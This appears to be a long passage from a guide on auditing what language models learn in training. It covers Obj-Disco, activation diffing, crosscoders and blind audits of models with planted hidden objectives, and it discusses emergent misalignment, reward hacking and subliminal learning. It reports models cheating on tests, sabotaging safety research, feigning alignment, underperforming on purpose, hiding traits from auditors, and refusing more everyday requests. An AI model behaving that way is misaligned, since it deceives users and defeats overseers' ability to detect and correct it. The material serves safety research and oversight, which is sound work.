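Adding more traits to the regression helps only up to a point. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987), in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, warned that very strong correlations between traits can seriously complicate the analysis, as can outside factors that affect fitness. If two traits have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated gradient is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so an overseer would need about ten times as many responses for the same precision.

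A gradient of zero doesn't prove that a trait has no effect on reward, either. The regression treats all the traits as separate causes, but Svensson points out that one may act through another. Suppose headings make an answer easier to read, and raters reward readability. If the overseer includes readability in the regression, the gradient for headings may be zero, yet adding headings to an answer would still raise its score.

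Biologists settle such questions by changing the trait. Male widowbirds with long tails might attract more mates because of their tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and mate more often. Malte Andersson cut and glued the tails of wild males to make them shorter or longer, and the males with lengthened tails mated more. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same logic when they tested reward models on rewritten answers.

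### What the covariance leaves out

Real training only approximates the reweighting. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution of responses. In practice, the algorithm stops before it reaches the optimum, and a network of limited size cannot raise the probability of one response without affecting similar ones. Training may also never sample a rare response. These limits are reasons to trust the exact figures less than the ranking of traits, at least for traits that are common in the base policy and have a clear gap in reward.

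Shared parameters are a more fundamental difficulty. In the formula, training reweights each prompt's responses separately. In a real model, the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, so training can also change answers that no one scored, as in emergent misalignment. The covariance with reward cannot predict such a change, because those answers received no reward.

Price's equation can still describe it, but only very generally. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the equation to write natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods in one form. Each update is a force multiplied by a metric, plus a bias and noise. The force is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias includes momentum, which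 keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier updates.

In a population under natural selection, the metric is the table of covariances among the traits, and the force on a trait that doesn't vary has no effect. Gradient descent has no such population, so the algorithm's designers choose the metric. In plain gradient descent, the metric is a step size that is the same in every direction, so the weights can move in directions in which nothing varied beforehand. Selection still needs variation among the scored responses to a given prompt, but that requirement doesn't limit what the updated weights will do elsewhere.

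Frank describes the formula as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". It shows that breeding and gradient descent share a structure, but unless an overseer knows how the weights produce the answers to an unscored question, they can't use it to calculate how those answers will change. They have to give the base policy and the trained model the same prompts and compare the answers.

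## Comparing the model before, during and after training

An overseer who wants to compare a trained model with its ancestor has to prepare before training starts, because nobody can question a checkpoint that the developers have deleted. Poultry researchers had to keep their 1957 chickens breeding for decades, but a saved base policy needs only disk space. The rest of the protocol is simple:

1. Save the base policy, and then a checkpoint at regular intervals, such as every hundred steps of reinforcement learning.
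2. Choose a broad set of prompts, many of them unrelated to the training task, and hold some back for later.
3. Give every checkpoint the same prompts, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and collect several responses to each.
4. Remove anything that identifies the checkpoint, shuffle the responses, and have people or a language model compare them.
5. Check every apparent difference on the prompts held back.

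The judges should work blind, unlike the scorers of Belyaev's foxes, because people tend to find what they expect. A judge who knows which response came from the finished model may see flattery that isn't there. Blinding is never perfect, since a judge who sees enough pairs may learn to recognise the trained model by its use of headings.

### Fixed lists and open searches

The simplest comparison uses a fixed list of traits. A judge scores each response for length, flattery, refusal and so on, and the overseer plots the averages over training. This can reveal changes in a trait that wasn't part of the objective, provided somebody put it on the list. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers trained two versions of a model, which differed in the last stretch of pretraining, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The reward depended only on the answer. Both versions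 ended at about 59% correct, so an overseer who tracked only accuracy would have missed that one lost 17 percentage points on a measure of refusal and the other lost 6.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding traits that nobody listed. In the first, a language model describes how two models' responses to a prompt differ, and software groups similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". In the second, a separate model reads the responses, and a sparse autoencoder picks out the features that are active more often for one model's responses than for the other's. Both searches used 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

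The researchers then measured the frequency and accuracy of each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge sees the difference, and accuracy is the share of those on which the hypothesis predicts the right model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both searches found that the newer version used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A simple count confirmed this. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer version's. When a trait is easy to count, counting is a good way to check a language-model judge.

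Rare traits are harder to find. One test model was trained on risky financial advice, and the description-based search correctly reported that it gave harmful advice. The accuracy was 100%, but the frequency was only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. An overseer who tried 50 prompts would have about an 18% chance of seeing no cases. Another test model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and both searches missed this. Few of the prompts could reveal the assumption, and the model seldom showed it even on those. An open search therefore still depends on someone guessing which prompts might bring out a trait.

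### Obj-Disco

Comparing two models shows what changed, but not whether the change earned reward. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use the reward and a series of checkpoints to look for traits that training favoured. Their method, Obj-Disco, describes each trait in a short phrase, such as "increase response length and verbosity", which they call a discovered objective. The phrase is a guess about what the reward favours, and it may be quite different from the objective the developers wrote.

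Obj-Disco builds its list one item at a time:

1. It samples 100 prompts and selects the 25 on which the objectives found so far predict the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the responses to these prompts change from checkpoint to checkpoint, three prompts at a time, and proposes two objectives for each group of three.
3. A language-model judge scores the responses on every proposed objective. Software adds each proposal in turn to a regression that predicts reward, and picks the one that reduces the error most.
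4. The method verifies that different judges give similar scores when they work from the phrase alone, and that the average score follows a smooth curve over training.
5. If the proposal passes, it joins the list. The method then repeats the process on whatever reward remains unexplained, until it has as many objectives as the user asked for.

The regression has the form

predicted reward = *c*₀ + *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂ + …

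where *s*₁ is a response's score on the first discovered objective and *c*₁ is that objective's weight. Suppose length is the only objective so far, and it predicts a reward of 0.5 for a response that actually earned 0.8. The unexplained part is 0.3. If the largest unexplained parts occur on questions about crime, the language model will read those responses next, and it may notice that the later checkpoints answer more freely.

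To test the list as a whole, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the discovered objectives alone and measured how much of the original reward it earned. It consistently earned over 90% of what the original trained policy did. This held both when they had built the reward from three known objectives and when they used public reward models.

The figure is easy to overrate because the researchers divide the new policy's reward by the original trained policy's without first subtracting what the base policy earned. If the base policy earned 0.7 and the original trained policy 1.0, a new policy that earned 0.9 would score 90% but reproduce only two thirds of the improvement. A trait can also matter a great deal to an overseer but contribute little to reward. In one run, "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for giving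 specific and clear advice. A list without the first trait might have predicted the reward almost as well.

That run came from a case study on harmful traits. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with a public reward model meant to favour helpfulness, then ran each search method 34 times. A language model judged whether any objective on each resulting list was clearly misaligned, for example by encouraging harm or prejudice.

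| Search method | Runs that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 of 34 (58.8%) |
| Obj-Disco choosing from a fixed list of 15 | 15 (44.1%) |
| Obj-Disco with prompts picked at random | 11 (32.4%) |
| Iterative filtering (propose many, discard those that fail verification, repeat) | 7 (20.6%) |
| A single pass by a language model | 0 |

Obj-Disco clearly did better than filtering or a single pass, but its lead over the fixed list could easily be chance (*p* = 0.33). A language model had proposed the fixed list's items after reading samples of the responses, so the list was better than one a person might write in advance.

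An overseer who relied on one run of Obj-Disco would have missed the problem 41% of the time. If runs were independent, three would all miss it about 7% of the time, or 19% if the true success rate were 42%, the low end of the researchers' confidence interval. More runs wouldn't help with a trait that the proposing model can't detect, because every run shares that weakness.

The runs also produced different lists of apparent changes. One listed growing permissiveness about illegal acts. Another listed less endorsement of illegal activities but more prejudiced language, and a third listed more disclosure of personal details. These could all be true of one model, but an overseer who saw only one list would investigate only one of the problems. It is better to pool the lists from several runs and test every item on new responses.

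Intermediate checkpoints seem to help. When Obj-Disco had only the first and last checkpoints, the new policies often earned less reward, and it found a misaligned objective in one of four runs, compared with three of four for the full method. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the full method's favour about 24% of the time.

People had difficulty recognising the objectives even from well-chosen examples. Obj-Disco illustrates each objective with a few prompts and the successive checkpoints' responses. Participants who saw four such examples picked the right description from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for random examples and 25% for guessing. Choosing examples carefully therefore helps, but an overseer should not expect colleagues to see a trait just by reading the samples.

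A follow-up test gives some evidence that the misaligned objectives were not simply false alarms. In one run, Obj-Disco had found that the model was giving more detail about illegal activities. The researchers replaced this objective with one that discouraged harmful advice, retrained the model on the amended list and ran Obj-Disco ten more times. None of the ten runs found a misaligned objective, which would be extremely unlikely if the method reported one 58.8% of the time regardless of the model.

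### Comparing what happens inside the models

A trait that no prompt brings out may still leave a trace in the model's activations. The most direct way to look for one is to run the base policy and the trained model on the same text and subtract:

**d** = average of (**h**_trained − **h**_base)

where **h** is a model's activations at one layer. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. They then translated **d** into the words it most resembled, and also added an enlarged copy of it to the trained model's activations while the model was writing. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the altered model produced recipes in response to unrelated requests.

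The researchers gave these results to a language-model investigator and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them, using at most five prompts per pair of models. Investigators that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These models were unusually easy to investigate because each model's training examples all shared one theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the investigators mostly failed. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial model.

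A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one shared list of features. Each feature has a direction **d**_base in the base policy and a direction **d**_trained in the trained model, and their lengths indicate how much each model uses it:

*R* = |**d**_trained| / (|**d**_trained| + |**d**_base|)

A feature that both models use equally has *R* = 0.5, and one that exists only in the trained model has *R* = 1. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that most features lie near 0.5 after both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, and that features specific to one model are relatively rare.

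Some of the apparently new features are artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. With a standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to belong only to the chat version, but most failed a stricter test. Crosscoder training penalises long directions, so it can shrink a feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model uses the feature a little. A crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat version and a combination of others in the base model.

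The researchers largely solved this by dropping the penalty and letting the crosscoder keep only the strongest features in each batch of text. Many of the remaining chat-only features made sense, such as one for questions about the model's own feelings and one for false statements by the user. To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat version's later layers. The half of the features that seemed most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half.

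Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an existing feature that training made active in new situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists the attribution of features to fine-tuning as one of the field's challenges.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes, because they are trained to minimise the total error in reproducing activations, and a rarely active feature adds little to that error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term to the loss for errors in reproducing the difference between the two models' activations. In all ten test models, they found features that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. This only matched the simpler method of subtracting activations, and these models too had been trained on narrow data.

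Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the list for each model instead, which allows them to compare models with different designs. One feature exclusive to Alibaba's Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Meta's Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In simulations where they knew the right answer, their method found more of the exclusive features but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety work, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. They also conjecture that such a comparison could have exposed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update before release.

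To follow a feature through training, an overseer needs the same list of features for every checkpoint. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in another. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how to get a shared list by training one autoencoder on activations from the base policy and all the checkpoints together, freezing it, and applying it to each in turn. An overseer who sees a feature grow should still be wary of relying on a single training run, because Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* that two runs with different random seeds differed internally by more than half as much as either differed from the base policy.

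### Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Nobody knows every trait of an ordinary model, so nobody can say how many a search has missed. Researchers get round this by planting a trait and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways that the model's developers did not intend. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

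Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 traits in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, hard-coding the answers to programming tests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They combined two ways of planting each trait with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each audit ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

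| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text with no chat format; a helper model writes the openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages; a helper varies the set-up | 53.2% |
| The model continues from opening words put in its mouth; a helper writes them | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
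| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The auditor did better with the first three techniques than with conversation alone, but only when it had the helper. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the auditor never tried it.

An unusual prompt helped the auditor find the trait that concerned Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely found it in conversation, and none of the tools for examining activations helped. But when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then asked how the model treated people from different companies, and found the trait in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

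Tools for examining internals helped with some models. On a model sceptical of laws regulating AI, a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's success from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16, because it found features about regulation. On the models with the more robust training against confession, these tools on average made the auditor slightly worse. Evidence also did not help when the auditor could not interpret it. In the model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder found features about programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the trait.

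The success rate, averaged over the tools, ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had planted the trait. An overseer who has tested a method on one type of planted trait therefore knows little about how well it will work on another type, or on a trait that nobody planted. But none of the auditor's tools compared the model with the original Llama. An overseer who has the base policy can ask both models the same question, which ought to make many of these traits easier to notice.

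### False alarms

An auditor in AuditBench could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. But a developer who retrains a model because of a wrong guess wastes time and may introduce a new problem, so an overseer also has to limit false alarms.

Suppose an overseer tests 200 candidate traits for a change between the base policy and the trained model. Each test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if training had not affected the trait. If the overseer counts a trait as changed whenever *p* is below 0.05, about ten traits will appear to have changed even if training affected none of the 200 (200 × 0.05 = 10). If training changed 15 traits and the tests detect 12 of them, the other 185 will add about nine false positives, so more than two in five of the reported changes will be false.

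There are several ways to correct for this:

| Rule | A trait counts as changed if | False hits if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | *p* < 0.05 | About 10 |
| Bonferroni | *p* < 0.05/200 = 0.00025 | At most a 5% chance of any |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | *p* is at or below a cut-off that depends on how many traits have small *p*-values | At most a 5% chance of any |
| Repeat on new prompts | *p* < 0.05 both times | About 0.5 |

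The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% among all the tests. It works however the traits are related, but it makes real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given change, the overseer would need about 2.6 times as many prompts as without the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule is less strict. The overseer ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of *k* × 0.05/200. She finds the largest *k* whose *p*-value is at or below its limit and counts every trait up to that rank as changed. The limit for the twelfth-smallest *p*-value is 0.003, so a trait in twelfth place with *p* = 0.002 passes, although it would fail the Bonferroni test. On average, at most 5% of the traits counted as changed will be false positives, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

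Since missing a harmful trait is usually worse than investigating a harmless one, it makes sense to use a lenient threshold for the search and a stricter one for confirmation. The overseer can retest every trait with *p* below 0.05 on the prompts held back at the start. If there are 20 such traits, dividing the 5% among them requires *p* below 0.0025, a much easier standard than 0.00025. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin made a similar correction when they asked people which of four policies behaved most like the original trained one. People chose the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, and its lead over each of the other three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons.

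Nobody can count the candidates in an open search, because a language model that reads 1,000 pairs of responses could report any of countless differences. The overseer can instead measure the false alarms by running the same search on two sets of responses from the base policy. Both sets come from the same model, so any difference the search reports between them is a false alarm. If it finds eight differences there and ten between the base policy and the trained model, the overseer has little reason to trust most of the ten.

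In a more thorough version of this check, the overseer swaps the labels on the two models' responses at random, prompt by prompt, and searches again. Repeating this many times shows how many differences the search tends to find by chance. It also accounts for traits that vary together. Length, headings and lists often increase together, so false hits tend to come in clusters, and a search that averages ten false hits may find none in one run and thirty in another.

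These corrections don't help when a judge consistently misreads a trait. If a judge mistakes warmth for flattery and training made the model warmer, the judge will wrongly report an increase in flattery on every new set of prompts. To catch this, the overseer has to read some of the responses or test the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in warmth.

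## Tracing a trait to its source and measuring its spread

An overseer who has confirmed that a trait grew during training still has to find out what rewarded it and where else it has appeared. OpenAI did both for a harmless habit, its models' growing fondness for the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Its staff worked in roughly this order, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026):

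1. Count the words in successive versions of the model.
2. Break the count down by setting to see where the words cluster.
3. Compare the rewards of responses with and without the words on the same tasks.
4. Track the words in settings where the suspected reward did not apply.
5. Search the training data of later models.
6. Remove the suspected causes.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from one response in a million or one in a thousand. The researcher had also suggested the words because they seemed common,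 which made the check more likely to pick up a chance rise. Stronger evidence came some months later, when GPT-5.4 used both words even more often.

The second investigation found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. A general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the clustering didn't prove that training was responsible. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

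OpenAI's staff next used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained either word with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

Comparing responses within a task was the right choice, since the covariance with reward also has to be calculated that way. But OpenAI reported neither the size of the difference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature responses scoring higher in 16. If the reward were unrelated to creatures, a result at least that strong would occur about 1.3% of the time. This would be weak evidence if the staff had searched dozens of reward signals for the most suspicious one, but the clustering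 had already pointed to Nerdy. The comparison also can't show that the goblins themselves raised the scores, because responses containing them were probably more playful in other ways too.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rose by nearly the same relative proportion. This is good evidence that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. However, some other signal could have raised both rates. To prove the spread, OpenAI would have needed a second training run without the Nerdy reward, and it didn't report one.

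Developers then helped the habit spread by reusing the model's responses as fine-tuning examples. The next model could learn to imitate a rewarded response that mentioned a goblin, and would then produce more such responses to reuse. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search showed that the habit could reach the next model through this data, but didn't measure how much of the habit came from it.

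OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the retirement, but they would have fallen by about two thirds even if the model had not changed, because nobody was using the Nerdy prompt.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention them "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. The best test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train a model from the start without the reward or the creature examples, but OpenAI's account includes no results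 from such a model.

### How a reward in one setting changes behaviour in another

A language model has no separate set of weights for each personality. When training makes response *y* to prompt *x* more probable, it moves the weights a small step along **g**, the gradient of log π(*y*|*x*). This is the direction that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. The same step also changes the log-probability of any other response *y*′ to any other prompt *x*′:

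change in log π(*y*′|*x*′) ≈ η*A*(**g** · **g**′)

Here η is the size of the step, *A* is how far the rewarded response scored above average, and **g**′ is the gradient for the other response. If the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and the step has no effect on the other response. If their dot product is positive, the step also raises the probability of the other response, even though nobody scored it.

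Suppose only two adjustable numbers affect how likely a goblin is to appear in a response. One, *a*, applies to every prompt, and the other, *b*, applies only with the Nerdy prompt. The log-odds of a goblin are *a* + *b* with the Nerdy prompt and *a* without it. Rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt raises *a* and *b* equally, because both have the same effect on the rewarded response. Once each has risen by 1, the odds of a goblin are 7.4 times their original value with the prompt and 2.7 times their original value without it.

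In this toy model, the nearly equal increases OpenAI observed would mean that almost all the change was in *a*. To confine a habit to one setting, developers would also have to train on other settings and score the habit lower there.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of overlap in real models. They fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow data, most of it harmful, and measured how the activations for various prompts changed. Activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions. On one measure, the shifts were more alike when the prompts had overlapped more before fine-tuning. Activations recorded before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the model behaved on different questions afterwards. An overseer might therefore be able to guess on which unrelated questions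 the model is most likely to misbehave.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more serious case of spread than the goblins. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and advocated enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on matched control data did not have this effect.

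Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, slightly more so with the subtle ones, but not when trained on the correct answers. When someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

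Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers produced the same effect. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have copied a malicious tone from it. The tendency was therefore probably easy to reach from what the model had already learned.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A villain or a sarcastic joker is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so strengthening such a character reduces the loss on the training examples. It also changes the model's answers on other subjects, such as banks. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they called the "toxic persona". Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned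 models' activations suppressed the misbehaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62%, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, the features whose activity grew most in training were not the ones that controlled behaviour best, and some features that could be used to induce misalignment could not be used to remove it. Finding a feature that can produce a trait therefore does not by itself show that training produced the trait through that feature.

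*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account with directions that researchers extracted before fine-tuning any model to misbehave. This makes it harder to argue that the directions merely reflect damage from the fine-tuning.

Another explanation is that further training of any kind makes a model forget its safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. But forgetting can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also saw broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

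A third possibility is that being bad in general is easier to learn than being bad only about cars. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no run that learned the data equally well while staying much better behaved. This possibility is compatible with the persona account, since a ready-made character would be one reason the general solution is easy to learn.

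Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the realigned model misaligned again, and much of the apparent speed of realignment disappeared. Their main results come from one model and one subject, but they are a good reason to check the effect of answer length before attributing a change in the model to whether the advice was risky or safe.

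### When models learn to cheat

In these experiments, researchers deliberately taught bad behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more natural source, reward hacking on programming tasks. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents added to its training text. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

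Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They reproduced the cheating easily, but found broad misalignment harder to reproduce. Among the runs that learned to cheat from documents alone, the average misalignment rate over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents had increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so cheating may not be the only cause.

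Other attempts found even less spread. Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on more varied programming tasks, with no documents about cheating, and the models cheated often but showed essentially no broader misalignment. In work by Wang and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored zero on the main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to invent facts and sabotage oversight. How far a trait seems to have spread depends partly on which tests the overseer runs.

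*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that cheating itself contributes to misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as cheating began and did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. The runs were not assigned to cheat or stay honest, so this comparison alone does not establish that cheating caused the rise. But models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed also stayed better behaved.

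Jose and Stastny then tried to prevent learned cheating from leading to wider misalignment. Before the model learned to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. An overseer therefore can't predict how a trait will spread by asking the model what it thinks of the trait. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable, did prevent the spread.

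### Rewarding good behaviour

Good behaviour can also spread. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment at OpenAI with 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The researchers generated difficult conversations in 12 subject areas, wrote criteria for a good response to each, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

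The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

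The researchers also ran a kind of control that the goblin investigation lacked. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. That model showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains were therefore caused by the reward and not just by the subject matter of the conversations.

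This training also had an unnamed side effect. The model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%. Refusals don't explain most of the gains. When the researchers compared only the cases where both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Many of these evaluations may depend on a common tendency toward honesty, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, so the 44 improvements can't be counted as independent successes. The error bars reflect variation between samples but not between training runs, and training runs differed considerably in the studies of cheating. The new model also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a model that had had no reinforcement learning, but the researchers point out that reinforcement learning could have caused this whatever it rewarded.

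### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out goblins because they were visible in the examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and test its limits:

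1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on what remains, without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" unusually often.

The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it tends to produce. Training the student to match those digits changes weights that also affect its preferences about animals, so those preferences can shift too. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, presumably because matching the same digits then requires different changes to the weights.

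Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the best rank varied by animal, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

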